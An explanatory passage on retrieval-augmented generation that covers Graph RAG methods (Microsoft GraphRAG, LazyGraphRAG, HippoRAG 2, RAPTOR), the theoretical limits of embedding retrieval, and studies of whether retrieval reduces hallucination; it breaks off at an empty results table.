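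The five triples form a graph with m = 5. One obvious division puts Oslo, Kestrel Labs, Orla Finch and Tromsø in one community, and Brightwater, Mara Lind and Bergen in another. For the first community, e_c and K_c are both 6, and for the second, both are 4. With γ = 1, modularity is [(6 − 3.6) + (4 − 1.6)]/10, or 0.48. Splitting the first community between Kestrel Labs and Orla Finch lowers modularity to 0.46, so the four entities stay together.

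The resolution parameter γ controls how finely the method divides the graph. At γ = 1.2, the division scores 0.392 with the same cut and 0.376 without it, so the method chooses the smaller communities.

Finding the best division of a large graph is computationally infeasible, so programs use shortcuts. The popular Louvain algorithm starts with every node in its own community and moves nodes one at a time to whichever community raises the score most. When no move helps, it collapses each community into a single node and starts again. But a node that moves out may have been the only link between two parts of its old community, and once the algorithm has collapsed that community, it can't separate the parts. In tests by Traag and colleagues, up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected, and up to 16% were in separate pieces.

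The Leiden algorithm adds a step between moving nodes among communities and collapsing each community into a single node. This step can split a community into better-connected parts. The algorithm's communities are provably always connected, which matters for Graph RAG because a summary of a disconnected community could cover two unrelated subjects.

Microsoft GraphRAG applies the Leiden algorithm repeatedly, dividing each community into smaller ones. The podcast graph had 34 communities at the top level and 1,310 at the lowest level that Edge and colleagues tested.

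### Community summaries

A language model then writes a report on each community. For the smallest communities, the software fills a prompt with descriptions of entities and relationships, starting with the relationships whose two entities have the most links combined. It stops at a limit, which was 8,000 tokens in the experiments. If a community is too large for the prompt, the software leaves out facts about its least connected entities, which may well be the rare facts that a model can't supply from memory.

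For a larger community, the software uses the same descriptions if they fit. If they don't, it replaces some with the shorter summaries of the communities inside the larger one. A statement in a top-level summary may therefore have passed through four pieces of model-written text: the description from one passage, the combined description, the summary of a small community and the summary of the larger one. Each time the model writes, it can drop a qualification or add something the source doesn't support.

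The top-level summaries of the podcasts totaled 26,657 tokens, less than 3% of the length of the transcripts. The lowest-level summaries totaled 746,100 tokens, almost three-quarters of the transcripts' length, which makes them more a reorganized version of the collection than a short overview.

### Global search and local search

Microsoft GraphRAG's global search is for corpus-wide questions, such as the one about complaints in 5,000 customer letters. It doesn't look for relevant passages at all. Instead, it uses every summary at a chosen level:

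1. The software shuffles the summaries and divides them into batches that fit in a prompt.
2. For each batch, a language model writes a partial answer to the question and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100.
3. The software discards answers rated 0 and sorts the others by rating.
4. It adds them to a new prompt until it reaches the token limit, and the model writes the final answer from these.

The shuffling spreads relevant material over several batches instead of putting it all in one long prompt, where the model might overlook some of it. With 8,000-token prompts, the 34 top-level podcast summaries need at least four batches and the lowest-level ones at least 94. This is a lot of computation for one question, but a complaint that occurs in hundreds of letters has a good chance of appearing in the answer. Vanilla RAG would use only the few letters most similar to the question. Edge and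 colleagues had an LLM judge compare the two methods' answers to such questions, and it preferred those from global search for their breadth.

The software has a local search for questions about particular entities. According to Microsoft's *Local Search*, this search compares the question with the embeddings of entity descriptions and starts from the closest entities. It collects linked entities, relationships, community reports and the original passages that mention the starting entities. It then ranks this material and keeps what fits in one prompt.

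This should do well on the question about Kestrel Labs. The combined description of Orla Finch mentions a founder, the company and a birthplace, so its embedding is probably close to the question's. Once the search finds her, it can collect A and B, the passages that mention her. It hardly needs to follow links in the graph, because merging the two descriptions has already joined the facts. If B's text didn't fit in the prompt, the model could still answer "Tromsø" from the description, but it would be relying on another model's summary of B.

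### Microsoft's later versions

Microsoft has since released several variations, most of them meant to reduce the cost. *GraphRAG*, a blog post from November 2024, describes a change to how global search picks community reports. A small model rates the top-level reports for relevance, and the search continues only into the communities under the relevant ones. On a collection of news articles, this cut the number of reports per question from about 1,500 to 470 on average.

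Microsoft's *Introducing DRIFT Search* describes a method that combines global and local search. The system first compares the question with the community reports using HyDE, which searches with a made-up answer. A model then uses the best matches to write a first answer and follow-up questions. A version of local search answers these questions and produces more follow-ups, normally for two rounds. One follow-up could be "Where was Orla Finch born?", the second search that vanilla RAG needed but didn't make.

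Building the graph is expensive too. Microsoft's *Indexing Methods* estimates that extraction makes up about 75% of the cost of indexing. It describes a cheaper option, FastGraphRAG, which uses conventional language-processing software to pick out noun phrases and link any two that occur in the same passage. Microsoft generally uses short passages of 50 to 100 tokens, since two phrases that close together are more likely to be related. A language model still writes the community reports, but it works from the original passages instead of descriptions. The resulting graph is noisier, and its edges have no names, so an edge between Orla Finch and Kestrel Labs wouldn't show how the two are related.

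Microsoft's *LazyGraphRAG*, also from November 2024, goes further and uses no language model until someone asks a question. It builds a graph of noun phrases, divides it into communities and embeds the passages, but writes no summaries. When a question arrives, a model splits it into three to five smaller ones. For each of these, the system:

- ranks the passages by similarity, and the communities by their best passages;
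- has a model check passages from the top communities for relevant sentences, moving into smaller communities after several in a row have produced nothing;
- stops when it runs out of relevant communities or reaches a set number of checks;
- groups the relevant passages by community and has a model extract the claims that bear on the question.

A model then writes the answer from the claims. Users trade cost against quality mainly by setting the number of checks, which Microsoft calls the relevance test budget. Microsoft reports that indexing costs the same as for vanilla RAG and 0.1% as much as for full GraphRAG.

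LazyGraphRAG therefore shifts the expense from indexing documents to answering questions. This suits a collection that people will query a few times, or one that changes daily. For a stable collection with thousands of users, generating summaries once could make more sense, and people may want to read the summaries themselves. In June 2025, Microsoft said LazyGraphRAG was part of Microsoft Discovery, its platform for scientific research, and of a preview of its Azure Local services.

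### HippoRAG 2 and personalized PageRank

In *From RAG to Memory*, Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) present HippoRAG 2, which uses the graph only to decide which original passages to retrieve. The answering model receives source text, as in vanilla RAG, not generated summaries. They argue that adding model-written text to the material being searched introduces noise, which hurts answers to factual questions.

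A language model first extracts triples from every passage. The subjects, objects and passages all become nodes, and each passage has an edge to every subject and object extracted from it. HippoRAG 2 also adds a "synonym edge" between any two names whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.8, rather than merging them. For one collection of 11,656 passages, the graph had about 141,000 edges from extracted triples and 1.13 million synonym edges, which made up 80% of all edges.

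The system compares the question's embedding with those of the triples and takes the five closest. A language model then removes the irrelevant ones. Up to five subjects and objects from the remaining triples become starting points for a search of the graph. Every passage is also a starting point, but with a small weight of 0.05 times its similarity to the question. If no triples remain after filtering, the system skips the graph and ranks passages by embedding alone. The earlier *HippoRAG* (2024) started only from entities named in the question.

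The search itself uses personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google originally used to rank web pages. Imagine a walker who starts at a chosen node. At each step, the walker either goes back to the start, with probability α, or follows a random edge from the current node. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run, which is how *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes it for a single starting node. In symbols, the score of node v is

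π(v) = α · s(v) + (1 − α) · Σ π(u) / deg(u)

where the sum runs over v's neighbors u, and deg(u) is the number of edges at u. The starting weights s(v) add up to 1. Nodes close to the start get high scores, especially if several routes lead to them, and nodes with no route from the start get zero. HippoRAG 2 sets α to 0.5, so the walker goes home every other step on average and rarely gets far.

Gutiérrez and colleagues give a real example, the question of which county the soccer player Erik Hort was born in. An embedding model ranked the passage about Hort first, followed by passages about Horton Park in Minnesota and the English county of Hertfordshire, apparently because the names look alike. HippoRAG 2 matched the triple (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello), so it started its graph search partly from Montebello. The passage placing Montebello in Rockland County came third, and the Horton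 Park passage was still second.

### The four passages as a graph

A simplified version of this search works on the Kestrel Labs question. Three of the invented triples form a path:

Oslo — Kestrel Labs — Orla Finch — Tromsø

Brightwater, Mara Lind and Bergen form a separate piece. The walker starts at Kestrel Labs, the only entity the question names, and returns there with probability 0.5. From Kestrel Labs, the walker is equally likely to move to Oslo or to Finch. From Oslo, the only way is back. The scores therefore have to satisfy four equations:

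- Kestrel Labs = 0.5 + 0.5 × (Oslo + Finch/2)
- Oslo = 0.5 × (Kestrel Labs/2)
- Finch = 0.5 × (Kestrel Labs/2 + Tromsø)
- Tromsø = 0.5 × (Finch/2)

The solution is 28/45 for Kestrel Labs, 8/45 for Finch, 7/45 for Oslo and 2/45 for Tromsø. Each passage's ranking score is the sum of the scores of the entities it mentions. A scores 36/45, or 0.80, C scores 35/45, or 0.78, and B scores 10/45, or 0.22. D scores 0 because no route reaches it.

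With a limit of three passages, the system now retrieves A, C and B. Evidence recall rises from 1/2 to 1 and context precision from 1/3 to 2/3. The answering model receives both facts, and no mention of another company's founder that could confuse it.

C still scores almost as high as A, although it doesn't help answer this question, because the walk measures closeness in the graph and C names the starting point. If there were room for only two passages, B would still be left out. The problem gets worse for entities with many links. If Kestrel Labs had offices in 19 cities, with a passage like C for each, all 19 would score 0.68 and B would score 0.02.

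HippoRAG 2's additions help here. Suppose its filter keeps only the triple from A, so the walk starts from both Kestrel Labs and Orla Finch. Each passage also has its own node, so it gets a share of an entity's score instead of all of it. Ignoring the small starting weights for passages, B now ranks first at 0.048, A ranks second at 0.040, and each of the 19 office passages gets 0.006. If the walk started from Kestrel Labs alone, B would again rank below every office passage. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the system picks the right triple at the start.

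It also depends on the names. Suppose passage B read "O. Finch was born in Tromsø" and the system didn't recognize O. Finch as Orla Finch. The path would break in two, with no way from Kestrel Labs to Tromsø. A synonym edge between the two names would repair it, if their embeddings were similar enough:

| Passage | Same name in A and B | "O. Finch" in B, no link | "O. Finch" in B, synonym edge |
|---|---|---|---|
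| A (founded Kestrel Labs) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| C (office in Oslo) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| B (Finch, Tromsø) | 0.22 | 0 | 0.06 |
| D (Lind, Bergen) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the synonym edge, B and D both score zero. If the system broke the tie by embedding similarity, it would pick D, and the prompt would contain A, C and D, as with vanilla RAG. With the edge, B's score is low because Tromsø is one step further away, but B still ranks third.

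A synonym edge is safer than a merger when it is unclear whether two names refer to the same entity. If O. Finch turned out to be Oscar Finch, a merged node would attribute his birthplace to the wrong person. An edge could still bring the wrong passage into the prompt, but the model would receive the name as the source gives it.

### Other designs

LightRAG, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model extract entities and relationships much as Microsoft GraphRAG does, but it skips the communities and their summaries. Gutiérrez and colleagues describe its search as working on two levels, one for specific details and one for broader topics. A model extracts specific and broad keywords from the question. The system matches the specific ones to entities and the broad ones to relationships, then adds their neighbors in the graph. A broad question therefore doesn't require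 a pass through every summary, but the index contains no description of the collection as a whole.

*RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the summaries and leaves out the knowledge graph. It embeds the passages, groups similar ones and has a language model summarize each group. It then embeds the summaries, groups those and summarizes again, which produces a tree with the original passages at the bottom. A search can return passages, summaries or both, so the same index serves detailed and general questions. RAPTOR doesn't extract or merge entities, so "O. Finch" causes no special trouble. But it groups texts by similarity, so A and B only end up under the same summary if their embeddings are close. In a large collection, A could easily be grouped with passages about companies and B with passages about Norwegian towns.

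*LinearRAG* (2025) keeps the entities but drops the relations between them. It links each entity to the sentences and passages that mention it, without using a language model to write triples. A and B would still be connected through Orla Finch, which is enough for this question. The graph can't contain a wrong relation because it has none, but the answering model has to work out from the passages that Finch founded the company.

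These choices greatly affect how many tokens indexing uses. Gutiérrez and colleagues indexed the same 11,656 passages with each system and counted 1.7 million input tokens for RAPTOR, 9.2 million for HippoRAG 2, 68.5 million for LightRAG and 115.5 million for Microsoft GraphRAG.

| System | Stores | Matches the question to | Gives the answering model | Pays for before any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
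| Vanilla RAG | Passages and their embeddings | Passages | Passages | Embedding |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | Passages, descriptions of entities and relationships, community summaries | Entity descriptions | A mixture of all of these | Model calls to extract, combine and summarize |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | The same | Nothing (it uses every summary at one level) | Partial answers | The same |
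| LazyGraphRAG | Passages, a graph of noun phrases, communities | Passages, then communities | Claims extracted from passages | Embedding and noun-phrase software |
| HippoRAG 2 | Passages, triples, synonym edges | Triples and passages | Passages | Embedding and model calls to extract triples |
| LightRAG | Passages, descriptions of entities and relationships | Entities and relationships | Descriptions and passages | Embedding and model calls to extract and describe |
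| RAPTOR | Passages and a tree of summaries | Passages and summaries | Passages and summaries | Embedding, grouping and model calls to summarize |
| LinearRAG | Passages, sentences, entities | Entities, then passages | Passages | Embedding and entity-recognition software |

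## What theory says about the limits of retrieval

Vanilla RAG and most Graph RAG systems start by comparing embeddings, so anything embeddings can't represent is a problem for both. Researchers have proved that embeddings have such limits, and have also proved results about why language models make false statements. The proofs rest on assumptions, and it is often unclear how well real systems fit them.

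### How many results an embedding can produce

An embedding's dimension is how many numbers it contains. Suppose four documents have one-dimensional embeddings of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The query is also one number, and a document's score is the product of the two. Any positive query ranks documents 4 and 3 highest, and any negative query ranks 1 and 2 highest. Four documents make six pairs, so the other four pairs can never be the top two.

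With two numbers, each document becomes a point on a plane. A query is a direction, and the documents furthest in that direction score highest. If three documents form a triangle and the fourth lies inside it, all six pairs are possible. A query pointing straight out through one side returns the two documents at the ends of that side. A query pointing the opposite way, from that side toward the far corner, returns the corner and the document inside. The arrangement matters, because if the four documents form a square, no query returns two opposite corners. (Cosine similarity ignores length, which in effect puts every document on a circle, so it needs three dimensions to produce all six pairs.)

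Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, connected this problem to a quantity called sign rank. Take a table with a row for every query and a column for every document, and write +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it isn't. The rank of a table of numbers is the smallest dimension in which dot products between row vectors and column vectors can reproduce it. Sign rank is the lowest rank of any table with the same pattern of plus and minus signs. If d is the smallest dimension that lets every query rank its relevant documents above all the others, then

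sign rank − 1 ≤ d ≤ sign rank

The table for the six pairs has a sign rank of 3, so d is either 2 or 3, and the triangle shows that it is 2. Other tables can have arbitrarily high sign rank, so no fixed dimension can handle every possible retrieval task.

### Why the bound is weaker than it sounds

If no query has more than k relevant documents, about 2k embedding dimensions are enough to retrieve them. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that the required dimension grows with k, not with the number of documents. The idea goes back to a 1985 construction, which Weller and colleagues acknowledge in the current version of their paper.

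Four-dimensional embeddings are enough to retrieve any pair of documents. If the documents are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, document t can have the embedding (t, t², t³, t⁴). The query (140, −69, 14, −1) then retrieves documents 2 and 5. Its entries are the coefficients of t, t², t³ and t⁴ in −(t − 2)²(t − 5)². Documents 2 and 5 both score 100, documents 3 and 4 score 96, documents 1 and 6 score 84, and all others score less. The same construction works for any pair among a billion documents.

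No one could use it, of course. Document 50,000 would have 6.25 × 10¹⁸ as its last number, and after scaling the vectors to equal length, the differences between scores would be far too small to store reliably. A useful bound therefore has to require a margin m, meaning that relevant documents score at least m above some threshold and irrelevant ones at least m below it. With vectors of length 1 and the threshold at zero, Weller and colleagues' bound for n documents, when every set of k must be retrievable, is

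d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/m)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The reasoning is that two queries with different answers must have vectors at least 2m apart, and only so many vectors that far apart fit in d dimensions. For 50,000 documents and sets of 100, there are about 10³¹² sets. With a margin of 0.05, which is roughly the largest possible for sets that big, the bound comes to 236 dimensions. The embedding models that Weller and colleagues tested have between 1,024 and 4,096.

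A lower bound can't show that 236 dimensions would be enough. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that a dimension proportional to k · log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient for a margin close to the best possible, where n is the number of documents and k is the number relevant to each query. With two relevant documents per query, going from a million documents to a billion raises the required dimension by only about half. This helps explain why embeddings of modest size work on very large collections.

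### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents about invented people and what they like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" Exactly two people match each question. All the matches come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 pairs, so the test requires a retriever to return nearly every possible pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 people's documents.

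| System | Evidence recall, top 2 of 46 documents | Evidence recall, top 100 of 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (4,096 numbers) | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| Gemini embeddings (3,072 numbers) | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 embeddings (4,096 numbers) | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| BM25 keyword search | 97.8% | 93.6% |

These scores are very poor for such an easy task. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly when given all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt. BM25 did well partly because the questions repeat the documents' words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by almost 90%, and it did worse than most of the embedding models.

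But a lack of dimensions can't explain why the models failed on the small version. Weller and colleagues also adjusted vectors directly to fit the right answers, without using any text, and found that 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents, while the models' vectors had thousands.

The same experiment also estimated how many documents a given number of dimensions can handle. The method failed at 10 documents with 4 dimensions and at 626 with 45, and extrapolating a curve fitted to the results gives a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions. These figures reflect the training method as much as the geometry, since four dimensions are in principle enough for any number of documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimize). Training then succeeded with close to five dimensions,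 almost regardless of the number of documents, although the margins could be small.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point to the query encoder, the model that turns a question into a vector, as the source of retrieval failures. On 20 datasets, including LIMIT, they kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known correct documents to compute a good query vector for each question. These vectors achieved an evidence recall of at least 95% on nearly every dataset, while the vectors that real encoders produced from the question's text rarely passed 50%. The document embeddings were therefore usually not the obstacle, although an encoder may never get near 95%, because choosing a vector is much easier when the correct documents are known.

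The Kestrel Labs question illustrates the difference. There may well be a query vector that ranks passages A and B first, but it would have to point toward Orla Finch, and the question doesn't mention her.

Training on similar questions doesn't reliably help. After fine-tuning, one of Wikum and colleagues' single-vector models answered its LIMIT training questions perfectly but had a recall of 6.8% on new ones. A model with one vector per token reached 99.8%. It matches each part of the question to the closest part of the document and adds up the results, which suits a task about finding one item in a list. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which fine-tuning closed much of the gap on LIMIT.

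Dimension can still matter. Agarwal and colleagues proved that for questions combining many conditions, each with alternatives ("red or blue, and cotton or linen, and ..."), single vectors may need a dimension that grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Using several vectors per document requires only polynomial growth. This is consistent with the 2k result because each query in their construction has a very large number of relevant documents. Even after fine-tuning, multi-vector models did about twice as well as single-vector models on their shopping benchmark. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) examined 500 failed searches by hand and attributed 40.2% to insufficient dimension, in tests with embeddings of at most 384 dimensions. That attribution is hard to make by inspection, since a failed search doesn't show that a better-trained model with the same embedding size would also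 fail.

### How missing links add up in a graph

A graph stores a chain of facts as separate links instead of representing the whole chain in one vector, but every link must be present. If extraction keeps each link with probability p, and the losses are independent, a chain of h links survives with probability pʰ. When p is 0.9, a three-link chain survives with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73.

| Chance of keeping each link | Two links | Three links | Four links |
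|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Losses are probably not independent, because a model that fails to recognize "O. Finch" as Orla Finch may lose several links at once. If all three links were always lost together, the chain would survive with probability 0.9. If no two were ever lost together, the probability would be 0.7.

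Repetition helps a lot more. If two passages state each fact and extraction from each succeeds independently 90% of the time, each link survives with probability 0.99 and the chain with probability 0.97. Extraction failures are therefore most worrying for facts that a collection states only once. The same calculation applies to vanilla RAG if answering takes three successful searches in a row. The value of p for a real collection has to be measured.

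There are a few theorems about searching a graph. *Query-Aware Flow Diffusion for Graph-Based RAG with Retrieval Guarantees* (2026) analyzes a method that spreads a quantity from starting nodes to their neighbors, much as personalized PageRank does, but takes the question into account as it spreads. It proves that the method retrieves the relevant part of the graph with high probability if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. *Geometric Gain Graph* (2026) derives a theoretical peak at a similarity of about 0.707 and uses it to choose which passages to link, but notes that this doesn't guarantee the best results in practice.

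Neither result is about whether the final answer is true or whether the retrieved text supports it. There appears to be no theorem showing that retrieval through a graph reduces hallucinations in either sense.

### When retrieved text helps

Retrieval can make a model less accurate, and simple arithmetic shows when. Suppose that a model answers a share b of questions correctly from memory. With retrieval, it gets a share g right when the search finds the needed evidence and a share w right when it doesn't. If the search succeeds with probability r, retrieval helps when

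r · g + (1 − r) · w > b

In an invented example, a model answers correctly 90% of the time when given the right passage (g = 0.9) and 30% of the time when given the wrong ones (w = 0.3). If it already answers 60% of questions correctly without retrieval (b = 0.6), the search has to succeed more than half the time to improve accuracy. For obscure facts, with b at 0.1, w at 0.05 and g unchanged, a success rate of 6% is enough. Retrieval should therefore help most with rare facts, and a poor search engine can make answers about well-known facts much less accurate. In practice, w is the hardest value to predict because it depends on how misleading the wrong passages are and whether the model ignores them.

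Developers can also bound the error rate of a finished system from a sample of its answers. If 12% of the answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions are wrong, a standard inequality gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 16%. *C-RAG* (2024) develops more refined guarantees for RAG. It covers cases where later questions differ from the test questions, and it uses the bounds to find settings that meet a chosen level of risk. Any such guarantee depends on whether the developer counts false answers or unsupported ones as errors.

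### Why models guess when the search fails

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation in two parts, one about training and one about grading.

The argument about training compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can take this test by labeling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that almost never produced errors would do well, so if no one could do well on the test, the model must produce errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

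error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements mislabeled) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies, and it tends to be small after a model's initial training on a large body of text.

Birthdays are a good example because there is no pattern to learn. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a model that never saw the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model is missing from the share that appear exactly once in its training text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The full theorem subtracts corrections from this figure, which can be large. With a million training examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8%, and with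 100 million about 18%, in both cases less δ.

Retrieval deals with this part of the problem when it works. If the prompt contains the person's birthday, the model can easily tell the right date from the wrong ones, and the bound no longer implies many errors.

Common grading methods also reward guessing. Suppose that the search for the founder of Kestrel Labs returns passages A, C and D, and the model assigns "Oslo" a 30% chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing earns 0.3 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. They point out that the same incentive applies to models with RAG whenever a search fails to settle the question.

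They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, apparently by mistake). Guessing "Oslo" would then score −1.8 points on average (0.3 − 0.7 × 3), so the model should abstain. On this account, better retrieval means the model has to guess less often, but a developer who wants it to abstain has to reward that separately.

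The theory doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a system that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Their training bound applies to models before they are trained to be assistants, and that later training often changes their calibration. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes the different position stated in its title.

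The grading argument has a bigger gap. It shows what a model would do if it maximized benchmark scores, and the review of benchmarks shows that many tests reward guessing. But neither shows that those tests are the main reason current models guess. That depends on how companies train them, and companies can penalize wrong answers in training however public benchmarks score them.

Confidence thresholds also work only if the model assigns lower confidence to answers that might be wrong. A model given the sentence "Vietnam has 63 provinces" from a 2024 passage could reasonably assign 95% confidence to that number, and it would give the outdated number under any threshold below 95%.

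## Experiments on whether retrieval reduces false answers

The simplest way to measure the effect of retrieval is to ask a model the same questions with and without it. In most such tests, retrieval greatly reduces the number of false answers. But it can also lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined, and some of those answers are wrong.

### An early test with chatbots

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, tested BART, the small model that Lewis and colleagues had used in the first RAG system. BART continued conversations about topics that its training conversations hadn't covered. One version answered from its parameters alone, and the others retrieved passages from Wikipedia. Researchers in the same lab read 100 replies from each version and marked those with factual errors.

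The share of replies containing an error was 68.2% without retrieval and 7.9–21.5% with it, depending on the design. In a conversation about favorite Elvis Presley songs, BART without retrieval named "Love Me Do", which is by the Beatles, and dated it to 1999. A version with retrieval named "Heartbreak Hotel" and gave the correct year, 1956. Another reply described the soccer player Thierry Henry as the current manager of Monaco, which was true when the researchers collected their copy of Wikipedia but not when they published.

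More passages made the replies less accurate. The best design made errors in 7.9% of replies with 5 passages and in 19.8% with 25. With only 100 replies per version, a gap that large is still unlikely to be chance, but another design's smaller rise, from 17.0% to 21.5%, could easily be. The second design's F1 score, which measures word overlap, was also higher with 25 passages, so choosing between its two versions by F1 alone would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

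The people marking errors worked in the lab that built the systems, which could have biased their judgments. BART is also very small by current standards, and a larger model should make fewer errors, leaving fewer for retrieval to remove.

### Web search on and off

OpenAI has published figures for much stronger models on two sets of short factual questions. Its *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes SimpleQA, which has about 4,000 questions on varied subjects, and PersonQA, which covers publicly known facts about people. The table shows the results for o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. The figures without browsing come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and a table that Willison (2025) quotes, and those with browsing come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

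| Test | o3 without browsing | o3 with browsing |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 54% right, 46% wrong | 95.4% right, 4.6% wrong |
| PersonQA | 59% right, 33% wrong | 96.6% right, 2.4% wrong |

Browsing removed about nine-tenths of o3's wrong answers, but it didn't make o3 abstain more often. On SimpleQA, right and wrong answers add up to 100% in both columns, and on PersonQA the share of questions without an answer fell from 8% to 1%.

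These conditions favor retrieval, because every question has a short answer that someone can look up. The figures also come from documents published months apart, and OpenAI sometimes updates a model in between. A browsing model might find a test's published answers online, a problem that OpenAI discusses for other tests. At this level of accuracy, errors in the reference answers matter too. ChatGPT agent, a related product, scored slightly worse than o3 on SimpleQA (91.4% right and 7.9% wrong). OpenAI found that some of the agent's "errors" came from more thorough research that contradicted the reference answers, for instance where Wikipedia may be inaccurate.

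OpenAI also tested longer answers. LongFact questions ask for detailed accounts of broad concepts or specific things, such as people and places, and FActScore questions ask for biographies. One copy of o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, and another checked them on the web. The next table gives the share of claims marked as false, first for answers written without browsing and then for answers written with it. The numbers come from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

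| Model | Broad concepts | Specific things | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, where it removed about three-quarters or more of the errors. It did little for broad concepts, and o4-mini's answers about them became slightly less accurate. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since a biography needs many specific facts that a model may not recall, while a general explanation mostly needs common knowledge.

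Browsing also helps less, in percentage points, as models improve. On biographies, it reduced errors by 18.5 points for o3 and 2.7 points for gpt-5-thinking, which made fewer errors without browsing than o3 did with it. But gpt-5-thinking got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong without browsing. It probably does better on biographies because it can leave out facts it doesn't recall, while SimpleQA asks for one particular fact.

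The grader also used the web, which is a weakness of this test. If a false page misled the model that wrote the answer, the same page could mislead the grader, which would then count the error as a true claim.

In the December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI reported that with browsing on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. Samaa TV reported that web access lowered the model's "hallucination rate" from 10.9% to 5.8%. According to Aigazine, 5.8% is the share of answers with at least one major error, while 0.8% of individual claims were wrong. These figures can both be right, because if an answer makes seven claims and each independently has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, the answer has about a 5.5% chance of containing an error.

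OpenAI's later hallucination tests compare newer models with older ones, rather than results with and without search. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. The comparison doesn't show how much of that reduction came from search.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) separately tests what a model can answer from its parameters, what it answers with a search tool, and whether its answers stick to a supplied document. A fourth test involves images. Separate scores are useful because a model could be good at finding facts online and still add unsupported claims when it summarizes a contract. But because the scores come from separate tests, subtracting one from another doesn't give the effect of search.

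### When the retrieved text is enough to answer

When a model with search gives a wrong answer, the search may have failed or the model may have misused good text. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates these two causes. It defines a question as having sufficient context if the information in the retrieved text allows some plausible answer. Passages A and B together are sufficient for the Kestrel Labs question, but A, C and D together are not, although each concerns the company or the founder of a company.

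*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error is named after. A passage placing the room at CERN is sufficient to answer it. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause the error is relevant but doesn't answer the question.

Under this definition, a passage can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false. For example, the outdated passage "Vietnam has 63 provinces" is sufficient for the question "How many provinces does Vietnam have?" A program can therefore apply the label without knowing the right answer, which makes it usable in a live system. Contradictory passages usually count as insufficient, unless the text also contains enough information to tell which one applies.

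People labeled 115 questions, each paired with its retrieved text, to test whether a program could do the labeling. To make the set hard, Joren and colleagues included text that was closely related to the question but didn't answer it. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro produced labels that matched the human ones 93% of the time. Labels based only on whether the text contained the reference answer matched 81% of the time.

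Joren and colleagues then had five models answer the same 115 questions. People had labeled the context as sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
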